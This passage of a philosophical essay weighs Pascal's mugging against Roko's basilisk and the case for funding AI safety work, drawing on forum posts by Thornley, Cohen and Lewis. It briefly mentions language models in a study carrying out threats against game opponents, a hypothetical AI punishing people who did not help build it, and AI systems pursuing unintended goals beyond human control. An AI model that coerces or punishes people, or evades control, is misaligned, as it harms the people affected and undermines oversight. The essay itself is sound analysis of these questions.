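Evidence about what the being wants matters far more. Suppose she had good reason to raise her credence that the god cares about this $100 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. The threat would become 500 times as probable, while the opposite threat would become no more probable. Refusing would now cost her about $5,000, so she should pay.

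Religions do offer evidence of this kind. Scriptures state what God commands and what happens to those who disobey, and many believers think God revealed this to witnesses. A miracle would support the doctrine of hell if it were much more probable given that doctrine than given its rivals, for example if a prophet announced the doctrine and the miracle together. A feeling of God's presence might be evidence that God exists without being evidence that he punishes anyone for ever. Someone who finds the witnesses credible can therefore fear hell and dismiss the basilisk without violating the parity principle.

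Nobody has witnessed the basilisk, so the only reason to think it would punish people who didn't help is Roko's argument about its incentives. If that argument fails, better AI doesn't make the punishment any more likely relative to its opposite. The basilisk's advocates would need evidence that AI systems use resources to punish past behaviour when doing so can no longer influence anybody. The language models in *AI Arms and Influence* carried out some of their threats, but against opponents who were still playing. If models kept spending resources to hurt players who had already left the game, with nobody watching, that would be some evidence for the basilisk's motive. So would a developer's announcement that it was training a system to do this. Repeated tests in which models didn't punish such players would be evidence against that motive.

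A person's response can also affect whether the basilisk exists. Sending $100 to a laboratory that is building the punisher makes the punisher more likely to exist and puts other people in danger, whereas sending $100 to a temple doesn't make it more likely that there is a god. If everyone ignored the threat, nobody would build the machine out of fear. A woman who cares about others therefore has a reason to refuse the AI's letter that doesn't apply to the god's.

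### Whether AI safety work is a mugging

The case for taking an AI catastrophe seriously is that powerful systems may pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and that people may be unable to stop them. Researchers can check some of these premises now, for example by testing whether AI systems follow instructions when they have an opportunity not to. The case doesn't rely on the basilisk, and the harm would not be a punishment for refusing to pay. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* nevertheless uses the basilisk to ridicule fears of superintelligent AI, since the idea came from the website of someone who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

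A request to help prevent that catastrophe could still resemble a mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Cohen imagines con artists who claim to be aliens in need of help. He answers that he would gladly give vast resources to a real alien, but needs some actual evidence first because he mustn't waste them on an impostor. When a reader comments that he is using the term "Pascal's mugging" imprecisely, Cohen replies that the structure is the same, with an enormous benefit multiplied by a tiny chance that the people asking for money can deliver it. He supports AI safety work but thinks the money should go to the approaches with the best likely return.

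Thornley (2026) argues in an April post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, that a high "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, doesn't show that AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging. This is a response to people who usually say that it does. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for someone's wallet. That person thinks there is only a 1 in a bajillion chance that the stranger can, but the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. The stranger then says that he can't be a Pascal's mugger, because the chance of hell is 50%.

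This is still a Pascal's mugging, even though the chance of hell is 50%, because paying lowers that chance only very slightly. Only that difference matters to the decision, just as only the difference between *r* and *q* mattered when there were opposite threats. With these figures, paying saves five people from hell in expectation, since the coin might have landed heads anyway. One commenter on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* said he might hand over his wallet because the situation was so far outside ordinary experience. The parity principle implies that it would still be a mugging if an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth replaced God's coin, and the commenter agreed with this later in the exchange.

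Thornley nevertheless denies that AI safety work is a mugging, because he thinks one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough. He argues that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is rather weak support, because a great many people are about that close to a president and most have no noticeable influence on one. The post says only that the probability is far above 1 in a bajillion, and a commenter asked for his estimate.

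If the work of 10,000 people would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, each of them lowers it by one in a million on average. Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of this size, so chances at least this large shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging. He agrees that people may be wary of a 10⁻²⁰ chance of an astronomical benefit. One in a million is below Buffon's threshold but far above Monton's, so even people who ignore small probabilities will disagree about whether to ignore this one.

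Another commenter on Thornley's post argues that the worry disappears when many small actions add up to a large change, because refusing each one leaves everyone worse off. This argument has the same form as the case of the billion missiles, and it works if the actions do add up. Giving many wallets to the stranger in the alley probably wouldn't add up to anything, because if he has no power over the coin, all of them are wasted.

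Pointing to a high probability of AI catastrophe is a better reply when the question is what a government should do. Someone who appears to be Thornley concedes in a reply that if a catastrophe is likely, the world or the US government can probably do something about it, so the missing premise, that action can help, is safe to assume. That premise is much more doubtful for a single person deciding on a career.

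The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* compares the case for AI safety research with the case for voting, where one person also has a small chance of affecting something large. A commenter in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion of Thornley's post, isn't persuaded by this comparison or by a similar one with cancer research. He says every voter helps maintain democracy, whatever the result, and cancer researchers make several useful breakthroughs every year. He thinks it is harder to make a difference in AI safety, and harder to know whether you have.

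Another commenter there notes that work meant to prevent a catastrophe might cause one. Many people in the field believe that some respected projects are making things worse, but they disagree about which. Thornley accepts that people should take this into account. If a project has a three in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a two in a million chance of causing one, it lowers the risk by only one in a million, and a small error in either estimate could mean that it actually raises the risk. The donor has to weigh opposite effects, much as the target weighed opposite gods, but she can ask the people who disagree what the project has done so far and why they expect it to help or hurt.
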